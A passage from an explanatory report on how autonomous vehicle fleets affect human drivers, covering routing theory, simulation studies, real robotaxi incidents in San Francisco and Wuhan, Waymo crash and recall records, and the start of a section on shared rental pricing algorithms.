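The increase is tiny, less than 0.01% of 959,625 minutes, and Battifarano and Qian call the example contrived and leave open whether anything similar happens on a real network. The increase is this small mainly because the fleet has so few cars with a choice. If the operator also controlled the other 950, raising its share to 28%, the same rule would make it send 500 cars down the long road. All 12,000 humans would then lose 30 seconds each. The total would rise by a still modest 3,250 minutes, or about 0.3%, but the loss would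 fall entirely on people outside the fleet.

### How large a fleet must be to reach the optimum

On parallel routes, a selfish fleet produces the system optimum only if it includes every car, unless traffic is already optimal without it. On other networks, a much smaller share of the cars can be enough. Battifarano and Qian calculated the smallest sufficient share for a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, with 76 road links, and for central Pittsburgh, with 5,449. They compared these shares with those a social fleet would need, and also looked for the largest selfish fleet that would leave traffic exactly as it was.

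| | Sioux Falls | Pittsburgh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest social fleet that reaches the optimum | 14% | 31% |
| Smallest selfish fleet that reaches the optimum | 33% | at most 83% |
| Largest selfish fleet that changes nothing | at least 79% | at least 57% |

The 33% is also an upper limit on the minimum fleet size. The solver ran for 24 hours without proving that no smaller fleet would be enough, and the true minimum could be about a quarter lower.

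In Sioux Falls, a selfish fleet with a third of the traffic can produce the optimum, while another with more than three quarters can make no difference, depending on which journeys each serves. The calculation allows any journeys to be assigned to the fleet, and in the best solutions most pairs of origins and destinations (about 95% in Sioux Falls and 85% in Pittsburgh) are served only by the fleet or only by human drivers. A real operator takes customers wherever it finds them, so reaching a 33% share would not by itself bring Sioux Falls near the optimum. Adding cars to a fleet that has produced the optimum can even undo it.

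When a selfish fleet reaches the optimum, both the fleet and the human drivers gain. In Sioux Falls, the fleet's journeys are 4.3% shorter than at user equilibrium, and the humans' are 3.3% shorter. In Pittsburgh, both save a little over 1%. The smaller social fleet shortens the humans' journeys in Sioux Falls by 5.8% but lengthens its own by 3.4%, so a private company would want to be paid to run it.

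Battifarano and Qian also roughly estimate who could assemble such a fleet. Ride-hailing cars accounted for at most 14% of the distance driven in the largest US urban areas, according to a 2019 report, whereas about 55% of drivers used a navigation app owned by Google. If any company was large enough to produce these effects, it was a navigation provider.

### Committing first

So far, the operator and the humans have adjusted to each other. An operator can instead commit to its routes and let the humans settle around them, which game theorists call Stackelberg routing. Theorems in Wan's 2015 paper imply that a single selfish fleet on two routes gains nothing by committing to fixed numbers of cars. On routes A and B, humans offset the choices of a fleet below 34%, and a larger fleet's best commitment is the split it would have chosen without committing.

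With two fleets, one can gain by committing to its routes first. In Wan's example, each fleet has half the cars. A slow road takes between 10 and 11 minutes, depending on its share of the traffic, and a fast one takes between 1 and 11. If neither fleet commits, each sends 36% of its cars by the slow road and averages 8.45 minutes. (The paper prints the equivalent of 8.28, but its cost functions give 8.45.) If one fleet commits to sending only 9% of its cars by the slow road, its rival's best response is to send 50%. The first fleet's average then falls to 8.25 minutes and the rival's rises to 9.17.

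Wan's fleet achieves this by splitting into two parts that each act in their own interest and ignore the delays they cause each other. The paper proves that the best such split benefits the fleet exactly as much as moving first would. It also proves that no one else on the two roads, including independent drivers, can gain from the split, and that they may lose.

An operator can also commit to being unpredictable. Suppose that a fleet of 300 cars tosses a coin every morning and sends all of them to route A or all of them to route B. The other 700 drivers know the odds but have to choose before they know the result. They settle with 607 on A and 93 on B, where both routes take equally long on average:

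| | Route A | Route B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fleet on A | 21.5 min | 15.2 min |
| Fleet on B | 12.4 min | 18.6 min |
| Average | 16.9 min | 16.9 min |

The humans lose half a minute a day compared with having no fleet. This is because congestion is convex, so 150 extra cars add more delay than 150 fewer remove. The humans can't avoid the loss by switching routes, since neither is better on average.

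A selfish operator would never do this, because its own cars always travel on the route they have just congested, so their trips average 20 minutes. The strategy is ideal for a malicious operator. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* proves that on two routes with convex travel times, a malicious operator should randomise between these two extremes if it commits to a strategy in advance. It might do just as well by reacting each day to where the humans are. According to the paper, this would cause less obvious chaos and so might attract less attention.

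A commercial operator may have a reason to randomise if it cares more about winning customers than about short journeys. If its routes are the same every day, it can't offer anyone a shorter journey than the quickest route, which that person could drive without joining the fleet. If it tosses a coin instead, it knows every morning which route will be clear and can reserve it for the customers who are hardest to please. A few cars that always took the clear route would average 13.8 minutes, three minutes less than any independent driver could manage.

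*Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* develops this idea in a model where people can switch between driving themselves and joining the fleet. The operator can often hold the whole market by copying the routes humans would have chosen. But when people differ in how much they like automated driving, the most successful operator uses highly variable routes, because it can't otherwise offer reluctant people something better than driving themselves.

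Travel times on each route then have two peaks, one for clear days and one for jammed days, and the average understates the harm to an independent driver. Someone who takes route A in the coin-toss example and can't be late has to allow 21.5 minutes instead of 16.4, even though the journey takes only 12.4 half the time. However, the paper's equilibrium results mostly concern fleets that already have the entire market, so they are better evidence that an operator could use unpredictable traffic to keep its customers than that a small fleet could use it to grow.

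## What happens to human drivers when a fleet joins them in simulation?

In most simulations, a small selfish fleet shortens its own journeys and lengthens human drivers' journeys, usually by seconds rather than minutes. This can happen even on two parallel roads, where in theory a selfish fleet shouldn't harm anyone once traffic has settled. The theory assumes that every human takes the quickest route, but simulated humans don't always do that.

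### Two roads and a thousand drivers

*Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025) contains the full version of the simulation with a thousand drivers. The simulation uses roads A and B from the previous section, where A is short but clogs quickly. When drivers update their estimate of a road's travel time, the latest trip counts for 20% and the old estimate for 80%. Each driver also has a fixed personal taste for each road, measured in minutes, and takes the road with the lower sum of estimate and taste, except on one day in ten, when the driver chooses at random.

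On day 200, an operator that can predict the humans' choices perfectly takes over some of the cars. Jamróz and colleagues allow 100 days for the system to settle, then compare the next 100 days with the 100 days before the takeover.

The mechanism is easier to follow if nobody chooses at random and everyone's estimates are correct. The fraction of humans on A is then

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>(*t*<sub>A</sub> − *t*<sub>B</sub>)/5</sup>)

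where the 5 is the spread of tastes in minutes. Before the fleet arrives, about 670 drivers take A and need 14.0 minutes, while 330 take B and need 17.5. The average is 15.2 minutes. The drivers on B could save three and a half minutes by switching, but they like B enough to stay, and this keeps A quicker for everyone else. Without tastes, everyone would need 16.4 minutes.

Now a selfish operator takes over 100 cars, 67 from A and 33 from B. It has no preference for B, so it sends all 100 via A, using the room left there by drivers who chose B. About 21 humans who only slightly preferred A then move to B, but the rest stay, and A ends up with about 683 cars. The fleet's journey takes 14.3 minutes, while the humans' average rises to 15.4 minutes, 14 seconds more than before. In total, the humans lose about 207 minutes a day and the fleet gains 84.

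The same calculation works for larger fleets. The last column shows the result if the same cars had no common operator and each took the quicker road.

| Fleet share | Fleet cars on A | Fleet's average | Humans' average | Everyone's average | Humans' average with no common operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | – | – | 15.2 min | 15.2 min | – |
| 10% | 100 of 100 | 14.3 min | 15.4 min | 15.3 min | 15.4 min |
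| 28% | 185 of 276 | 15.2 min | 15.2 min | 15.2 min | 15.8 min |
| 50% | 297 of 500 | 15.2 min | 14.8 min | 15.0 min | 16.4 min |
| 75% | 438 of 750 | 15.1 min | 14.2 min | 14.9 min | 16.4 min |
| 100% | 597 of 1,000 | 14.8 min | – | 14.8 min | – |

Once the fleet has more than about 110 cars, they delay one another so much on A that the operator starts moving some to B. When the fleet makes up 28% of all cars, the operator divides them between the routes exactly as the drivers they replaced did, so nobody's journey changes. Above that share, the operator eases congestion on A, and the humans gain more than the fleet does. In the full simulation, Jamróz and colleagues find this turning point at around 25%.

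When the fleet controls half the cars, its trips take about five seconds longer than those of the humans it replaced. The operator picks the best split for each day's traffic, but the remaining human drivers then fill the space this frees on A. The fleet would do slightly better if it copied the drivers it replaced.

As the last column shows, a fleet of 100 does just what 100 separate cars would do if each looked for the quickest road, so the harm to humans at that size doesn't come from coordination. With larger fleets on these two roads, the humans are better off when one operator controls the cars. When the fleet makes up half the cars, the humans need 14.8 minutes, but they would need 16.4 if each of those cars chose for itself. Central control made no difference to the altruistic cars in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, but it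 does with selfish cars.

### Tastes, traffic and foresight

The assumption that the operator has perfect foresight hardly matters in these settled cases, because the same number of humans take each road every day and the operator could use yesterday's counts instead.

The results depend much more on how widely drivers' tastes vary, and the default spread is large. It implies that on a journey of about 15 minutes, half of all drivers would accept more than five and a half extra minutes to use their preferred road. The paper calls this spread "perception bias", and it can also represent misjudged travel times. With a spread of one minute instead of five, the turning point in the calculation above falls from 28% to about 6%, so only very small fleets would harm anyone.

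When Jamróz and colleagues varied the spread for a selfish fleet, they found the same tendency. With strong tastes, small fleets gained more and humans tended to lose a little. With weak tastes, both groups gained, humans more than the fleet, most clearly when the fleet was large. So 25% is not a general threshold that a city could write into a rule.

The fleet's effect on human drivers also depends on the amount of traffic. With only 250 cars, A takes about 6 minutes and B takes 15, yet about 35 drivers still choose B. If an operator takes control of half the cars and sends them all via A, their average time falls from 7.2 minutes to 6.1, while the humans' average rises by ten seconds. In light traffic, a larger fleet does humans more harm because the operator never has a reason to use B. At intermediate levels of congestion, the simulated humans did better than the fleet. Near gridlock,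 with 2,600 cars on roads built for 1,300, whether a car belonged to the fleet made almost no difference.

### Fleets that help or harm on purpose

A small social fleet sends all its cars via B, which lengthens its own journeys and shortens the humans'. An altruistic fleet's own journeys lengthen steeply as the fleet grows.

The disruptive fleet will lose up to nine minutes of its own time to delay the humans by one, and the malicious fleet will accept any delay to itself. While these fleets are small, they act much like a selfish fleet, since crowding A both saves them time and hurts the most people. Large ones make traffic swing back and forth between the roads, because the operator redirects its cars faster than humans revise their estimates. Foresight does matter for these large fleets. But a large enough fleet using this strategy slows everyone down, including itself.

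In another experiment, drivers could join or leave the fleet after the takeover. They considered switching only if they expected to gain more than a minute, and an expected gain of ten minutes gave them a 50% chance of switching that day. If the only benefit of joining was a shorter travel time, a selfish fleet settled at a share of about 20%, which is within the range where human drivers are worse off. If people minded time in the fleet much less than time at the wheel, the fleet grew large and the remaining drivers had shorter journeys than before.

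Malicious and disruptive fleets tended to end up with the largest shares. This could give a commercial operator a motive to use strategies that otherwise look pointless. However, Jamróz and colleagues note that switching is poorly understood and their model of it is simple.

### Learning on real street maps

A two-road model leaves out traffic lights, junctions and drivers with different destinations. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) presents free software that includes them. The software takes a real street map and a list of trips, and uses the traffic simulator SUMO to move each car individually. Simulated humans first spend 100 or more days learning their routes. Autonomous vehicles (AVs) then replace some of them and learn by *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error in which choices that earn a higher reward become more frequent. The AVs stop learning in a final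 test phase. They drive exactly like the humans' cars throughout, so any difference comes from the choice of route.

In the software's Manhattan example, AVs arrived sooner than humans at fleet shares of both 12.5% and 20%, but their advantage was smaller at 20%.

Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, used an earlier program on the streets of Csömör, a small Hungarian town. They turned 377 of 1,200 drivers into AVs and gave all of them the same reward in each experiment:

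| What each AV tried to do | Change in AVs' travel time | Change in humans' travel time | Change for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shorten its own journey | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Shorten its own journey and the AVs' average | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Shorten its own journey and everyone's average | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Shorten everyone's average | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Lengthen the humans' average | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

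The selfish AVs crowded onto the best routes, and some humans moved from those routes to worse ones, much as on roads A and B. The humans' loss was small, and total travel time fell. Adding the other AVs' journeys to the reward made almost no difference. The AVs rewarded for shortening everyone's journeys made traffic worse overall, so they had failed to learn how to do it.

The Csömör study let humans resume learning for the last 2,000 simulated days, but several other studies keep the humans' habits fixed once the AVs arrive, which can exaggerate the harm. On roads A and B, the humans' average travel time would rise by 21 seconds instead of 14 if none of them could react to the fleet of 100. The fleet would also gain less, because no human would make room for it on A.

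### When the cars fail to learn

In some simulations, humans lose time because the AVs choose badly. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark with 29 real road networks. It tests four standard learning algorithms on three of those networks, with 40% AVs and 6,000 days of training. Two algorithms reward each AV for its own travel time, and the other two reward all AVs for the group's travel time.

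QMIX, which uses the shared reward, was the only algorithm that ever made the AVs faster than the human drivers they had replaced, and it did so only in the smallest town, St. Arnoult, in two runs out of three. In its best run there, the AVs averaged 3.12 minutes, compared with 3.15 before they arrived, and the remaining humans' average rose to 3.25. In Ingolstadt, even the best algorithm left the AVs 8% slower than the drivers they had replaced, while the remaining humans' times hardly changed.

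A rule with no learning did better in St. Arnoult. Each AV took the route that would be quickest on empty streets. The AVs averaged 3.01 minutes, and the humans again averaged 3.25. As with the 100 cars on road A, the AVs gained and the humans lost without coordination.

Learning can fail on far simpler networks. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 cars and two routes, where everyone is best off on the shorter one. With only human drivers, journeys averaged 53 seconds. The researchers then replaced ten of the drivers with AVs, and only two of seven algorithms learned to send the AVs along the shorter route within about 8,000 simulated days, or 22 years of daily commuting. With the other five, the AVs chose almost at random, and the humans' average rose to between 66 and 72 seconds.

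Human drivers did worse in this case when they could change routes. When each had a 10% chance of trying the other route, average human travel times were 74 and 78 seconds even under the two successful algorithms. Simulations that hold human route choices fixed can therefore understate the harm as well as exaggerate it.

An operator could avoid years of disruption by training its cars in a simulator first, but Psarou and colleagues argue that current models of human route choice aren't accurate enough for this. Their results concern one family of methods, though. An operator with a decent traffic model could calculate how to divide its cars, as the operator on roads A and B does, instead of having each car learn separately.

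### Making each car count the delay it causes

By October 2026, training had improved enough for AVs to outperform the humans they replaced in Ingolstadt. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,035 vehicles there, each with four possible routes. After 300 days, they replaced 40% of the drivers with AVs, kept the remaining humans' habits fixed and trained the AVs for 10,000 days. When each AV optimized only its own journey, AVs became 3.7% faster and humans 1.7% slower. Journeys in URB's version of Ingolstadt take about 4.2 minutes, so humans lost roughly four seconds per journey.

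Psarou and colleagues then changed the reward so that each AV also counted its *marginal cost*, the delay that its presence causes everyone else. To measure this, they run the day's traffic again without that car and compare the other vehicles' travel times. The reward for car *i* is

*r*<sub>i</sub> = −*e*<sub>i</sub> − *w* · *m*<sub>i</sub>

where *e*<sub>i</sub> is its own travel time, *m*<sub>i</sub> is the total delay it causes others and *w* is the weight on that delay. Suppose a car takes 240 seconds and delays the others by 100 seconds in total. With a weight of 0.1, its reward is −250.

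This change reduced the humans' loss from 1.7% to 1.1%. Travel time for all vehicles was 0.9% shorter than before the AVs arrived, compared with 0.5% shorter when the AVs were purely selfish. The paper also reports that the AVs gained from the change, but their saving rose only from 3.74% to 3.79%, and results varied by about 0.7 percentage points between repeated runs, so it is safer to say that the AVs lost nothing measurable.

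In principle, a weight of 1 should align each AV with the whole system. The car's route doesn't affect the rerun without it, so a change of route that raises its reward by one minute must cut everyone's total travel time by exactly one minute. In practice, even raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the humans' loss by only another 0.1 percentage points, while leaving the AVs 1.3 points worse off and traffic as a whole 0.5 points worse off. At 0.5, overall travel times worsened again.

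The reward itself can't explain this, so the problem probably lies in the learning. One possible cause is a noisy signal, which a higher weight amplifies. Removing a car can change which drivers catch which green lights all over town, and the sum of a thousand such small changes is erratic.

The same group had already tried a version of this reward on the 22-car problem. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* that three algorithms that had failed with a selfish reward found the right route with the new one, some within about 100 days. This case was easy because the best route for each car was also the best for everyone. In Saint-Arnoult, where the two differ, they replaced 10 of 111 drivers, and the new reward cut total travel time by only five seconds, from 27,494.

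The reward also takes a lot of computation. Each AV needs its own rerun of every training day, so 414 AVs and 10,000 days require about 4.1 million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues found a version that needs fewer simulations because it applies the reward only to the 40% of AVs whose route choices seem to affect total travel time most. It takes about 2.5 million simulations, including the 800,000 needed to identify those AVs, and leaves the humans 1.25% slower.

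However, AVs that count other people's delay may travel more slowly themselves. When only the most influential 10% of AVs had the new reward, they ended up 0.2% slower than before the switch, while the selfish AVs were 4.2% faster. Separate owners would have little reason to adopt the new reward. A single operator could spread the loss over its whole fleet, but a selfish operator would be unlikely to do so without a toll or a legal duty.

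## What has happened on streets where robotaxi fleets already run?

Robotaxi fleets are still too small to change city traffic in the way routing models predict. They have delayed other people mostly when many cars got stuck, or made the same mistake, at around the same time. But the largest American operator's cars crash less often than human drivers, and one software update can correct a fault in all of them.

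### Fleet sizes and fleet shares

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest fleet in the United States. Its two recalls in November 2026 each covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, as DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports. It doesn't publish figures for each city, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, passes on estimates that Bloomberg made in September. These are the six largest local fleets:

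| City | Waymo cars | Service area | Cars per km² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 km² | about 1.4 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 km² | about 2.9 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 km² | about 0.6 |
| Austin (through Uber) | over 300 | over 390 km² | about 0.8 |
| Atlanta (through Uber) | over 200 | over 260 km² | about 0.8 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 km² | about 0.8 |

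Even in Los Angeles, where they are densest, Waymos probably make up closer to 1% of traffic than 10%. Their share would be 10% only if there were no more than 29 vehicles on each square kilometre, and a single kilometre of one busy lane can hold that many. The share may be higher around depots and popular pick-up points. On roads A and B in the previous section, a selfish fleet of 1% would delay human drivers by a second or two per trip, which is too little to detect on a real street. It would begin to help them only after growing past 25%.

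The other large operator is Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese technology company Baidu. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a summary of Baidu's results, reports that Apollo Go was present in 30 cities by October 2026 and drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter. Some of those cities host only tests. Waymo drove about 54 million kilometres in California alone in the same quarter. If Apollo Go's cars drive as far per day as Waymo's Californian ones, it has very roughly 1,300 of them in use. Tesla, Zoox, Pony.ai and WeRide also run robotaxis, but *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) calls Waymo the clear leader in the US.

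### Why cars in a fleet fail together

Suppose 800 cars are on the road when the traffic lights go out, and each has a 1% chance of freezing at a dark junction. If each car has a different driver, about eight will freeze, and almost never more than twenty. If all 800 follow the same policy, the average can still be eight, but with no cars freezing in 99 out of 100 blackouts and all 800 freezing in the other one. Traffic can get around eight stalled cars, but 800 would block one another and all need help from the same people.

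A shared remote team can quickly fall behind when many cars need help at once. If the team can answer 40 requests a minute and normally gets 30, a blackout that doubles requests to 60 makes the queue grow by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait five minutes, probably in the middle of traffic. Human drivers may also hesitate at a dark junction, but they don't have to wait for someone else to decide for them.

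### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) reported to the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

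Even on that day, most crossings went well, and the cars got past more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The table combines Waymo's account with the city's, which comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights fail. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them at first, by its account. |
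| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic. |
| 3:00 | Waymo starts to call some cars back because its own depots have lost power. Around this time, emergency dispatchers begin phoning its hotline. |
| 5:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
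| 5:32 | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo blocks one of their vehicles. At 5:53 a dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo. |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives more reports of trouble with robotaxis than at any other time that day. |

The fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer during those eleven hours. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases somebody had to fetch the car, according to SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority. (Its account also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops.)

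The effect on traffic as a whole is much less certain than the delay to the ambulance. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked buses or other Muni vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The agency thinks its staff were too busy to record every case, but warns that the robotaxis' effects are hard to separate from those of the blackout. Waymo says ordinary congestion or other drivers caused some of its vehicles' long stops. Most of the extra emergency calls that day were unrelated to robotaxis.

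Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. More central coordination might have helped. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody had to free them in the right order. That is difficult if the remote team deals with each car separately. Waymo eventually managed the fleet as a whole, telling all the cars to pull over and then bringing them home in waves, but by then the queue of requests had been growing for almost an hour.

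Since then, Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether this would be enough in an earthquake. SFCTA reports that at a hearing in March 2026, the company declined to disclose how many cars it has per remote employee or how long its stalled cars had blocked the streets.

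### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan, many of them in the middle of the road. Police blamed a "system failure", without specifying whether the fault was in software, a server or the network (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). An officer quoted by fnnews (2026) said that signals to about 100 cars had cut out at the same time. If so, the cars shared a technical point of failure, unlike those in San Francisco, which shared a rule for handling uncertain situations.

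*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that passengers were stranded for hours and that videos showed other vehicles running into stopped robotaxis. Passengers could open the doors with an emergency button, but many were afraid to step out into moving traffic. Nobody was injured.

After the stoppage, Apollo Go suspended paid rides across Wuhan, and in November it was still running road tests there to prepare for a phased return, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). Regulators told companies across the industry to inspect their own operations, and several of Baidu's competitors slowed their expansion. An operator's mistake can take its whole fleet off the road, whereas a city's other taxis keep running when one driver causes an accident.

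### Correcting every car at once

In autumn 2025, officials in Texas reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. The cars slowed or stopped, then drove on while children could still be crossing. Waymo changed the software and later registered the change as a recall. The update reached the cars more thoroughly than any authority could retrain 3,000 human drivers. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that all 3,067 affected cars had the new version by 17 November.

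But the update didn't solve the problem. Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than people do, but the Austin school district reported five more violations that November (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). By the following January, the district had counted 24 violations in total (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026).

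In one of the later cases, a remote employee's wrong answer led a car to pass a school bus it had correctly stopped for. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for the bus in Austin. The car sent a question to a remote employee in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo did.

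Waymo has found it harder to fix how its cars handle closed freeway lanes. In June 2026, it recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 had driven into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The company returned to freeways at the end of July. Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, none of which led to a collision or injury. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company's remedy so far has been to withdraw from freeways nationwide. A mistake in handling police hand signals was easier to correct, and Waymo had updated the software before it filed the recall.

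### Crash rates

In studies comparing the two, Waymo's cars have crashed much less often than human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2024) compared 7.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without anyone at the wheel with human crash rates. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), they found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile. A follow-up study at 56.7 million miles divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

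Such comparisons need to account for the kinds of road robotaxis drive on and for the many minor crashes between human drivers that never reach the police. Insurance claims don't depend on police reports, and they also suggest that robotaxis are safer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in four cities, in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers. Compared only with drivers of new cars that have modern safety features, Waymo still had 86% and 90% fewer.

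Researchers can make this comparison only for companies that publish their mileage, so the results apply to Waymo and may not hold for other robotaxis. The studies also cover only a fraction of Waymo's driving, which passed 200 million miles in February 2026. Nearly half of its miles in California are now driven without a passenger, so there are fewer people in the car to be hurt. That could explain part of the gap in injuries, but hardly the gap in property damage.

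A crash rate is a poor measure of the danger of correlated failure. A fleet can go a year with very few crashes and then block a city's ambulances for an evening. If no car hits anything that evening, the crash rate improves slightly. Cities need a measure of correlated failure as well as the crash rate.

### Human drivers on the same platform

In Austin and Atlanta, passengers book Waymos through Uber, whose app also offers rides with human drivers. A platform that offers both decides whether a robotaxi or a human driver gets each trip. Suppose 600 drivers work eight hours a day, earn $12 a trip and can each complete two trips an hour. Passengers want 1,200 trips an hour during two peak hours and 600 an hour during the other six. The drivers then average $15 an hour.

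Now the platform adds 150 robotaxis that can also do two trips an hour. It can treat all cars alike or give trips to the robotaxis first, which is tempting if it doesn't have to pay anyone for those trips.

| | Driver's pay per hour, if all 600 stay | Drivers who leave before pay returns to $15 | Peak passengers then left without a car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cars treated alike | $12 | 150 | none |
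| Robotaxis first | $9 | 300 | 25% |

Half of drivers' loss in pay comes from having more cars, and half from giving robotaxis priority. Priority hurts drivers most in quiet hours, when robotaxis can take half of all trips.

However, the platform still needs human drivers at peak times. To keep the 450 drivers needed to serve everyone, it would have to raise their peak pay from $12 to $18 a trip, which would cost exactly as much as it saves by giving robotaxis priority. So giving robotaxis priority saves money overall only if drivers have no equally good work elsewhere, perhaps because they are still paying off a car, or if enough of them are willing to work only at the peak.

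Drivers can also move to trips that robotaxis don't serve, such as those that leave the service area. As more drivers move, pay for those trips falls until no driver can earn more by moving. This is the same kind of equilibrium as at the two bridges.

The numbers above are invented, and the public figures on robotaxi trips don't show how drivers' real earnings have changed. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Some of those passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, so it isn't clear how many rides human drivers lost. The best chance to find out may be in Wuhan, where thousands of passengers suddenly had to travel some other way. Comparing drivers' pay there before and after 31 March, with a similar city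 as a control, would show much more than ride counts do.

### Routing and empty miles

None of these filings, recalls and hearings documents an operator that routed its fleet to save time by delaying other drivers. An operator with a share of about 1% would also gain little from doing so. But the public data couldn't reveal such a policy, because California redacts the number of robotaxi trips in each neighbourhood and Waymo claims confidentiality for the details of where and how long its cars stop.

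In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California, about 16 million of them without a passenger. That share was 47.9%, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may be moving into position for new service areas, or that the return to freeways may have left them badly distributed. Human ride-hail drivers also travel empty between passengers, so not all of these miles are extra traffic.

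Waymo's cars make up around 1% of the traffic, so its empty cars mostly delay other road users. The delay to Waymo's own fleet is too small to be a reason to park the empty cars.

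## What happens to prices when rivals share one pricing algorithm?

Rivals that take their prices from one program can end up charging more than they would in competition, whether or not they have agreed to. The best evidence comes from American apartment buildings, where sharing pricing software probably added about $25 a month to the rents it set in 2019. But landlords who used the software cut rents faster than others in the 2008 to 2010 recession, so tenants don't always lose from it.

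### How rental software sets a rent

Owners of large American apartment buildings often hire a management company to run them and set the rents. These companies track leases, payments and vacancies in specialised software, and since the early 2000s some vendors of this software have also offered to calculate rents. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) describes the two main products: YieldStar, from the company RealPage, and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought from a competitor in December 2017.

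The calculation starts with the building's own records. The program looks at current rents and vacancies and forecasts supply and demand. According to a RealPage document quoted in Calder-Wang and Kim's conference slides, these internal figures come first when the program decides whether a rent should rise, fall or stay the same. To decide by how much, it needs to know how many renters a higher rent would drive away. It estimates this from pooled, anonymised rents, which almost certainly include those of other clients. (A settlement proposed in November 2025 restricts RealPage's use of competitors' non-public data.)

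The program then recommends a rent for each type of apartment and length of lease. The manager sees a screen with the options "Accept Rates" and "Review Rates", and can follow, change or ignore the recommendation. Managers reportedly accept 80 to 90% of recommendations.

So the vendor effectively sets most of its clients' rents. Whether that makes it a fleet operator depends on its program's objective, specifically on which estimate of renters' behaviour the program uses. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a typical building loses about 3% of its tenants if it alone raises its rent by 1%. If all the large buildings in their data raised rents by 1% together, they would lose only 1.3%, because tenants would find the same increase at nearby buildings. A program that uses the first figure optimises each client's rents separately, while one that uses a figure for all its clients together would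 set rents as if one landlord owned all their buildings. RealPage's exact method isn't public, so outsiders have to infer the objective from the rents.

### Two landlords and one vendor

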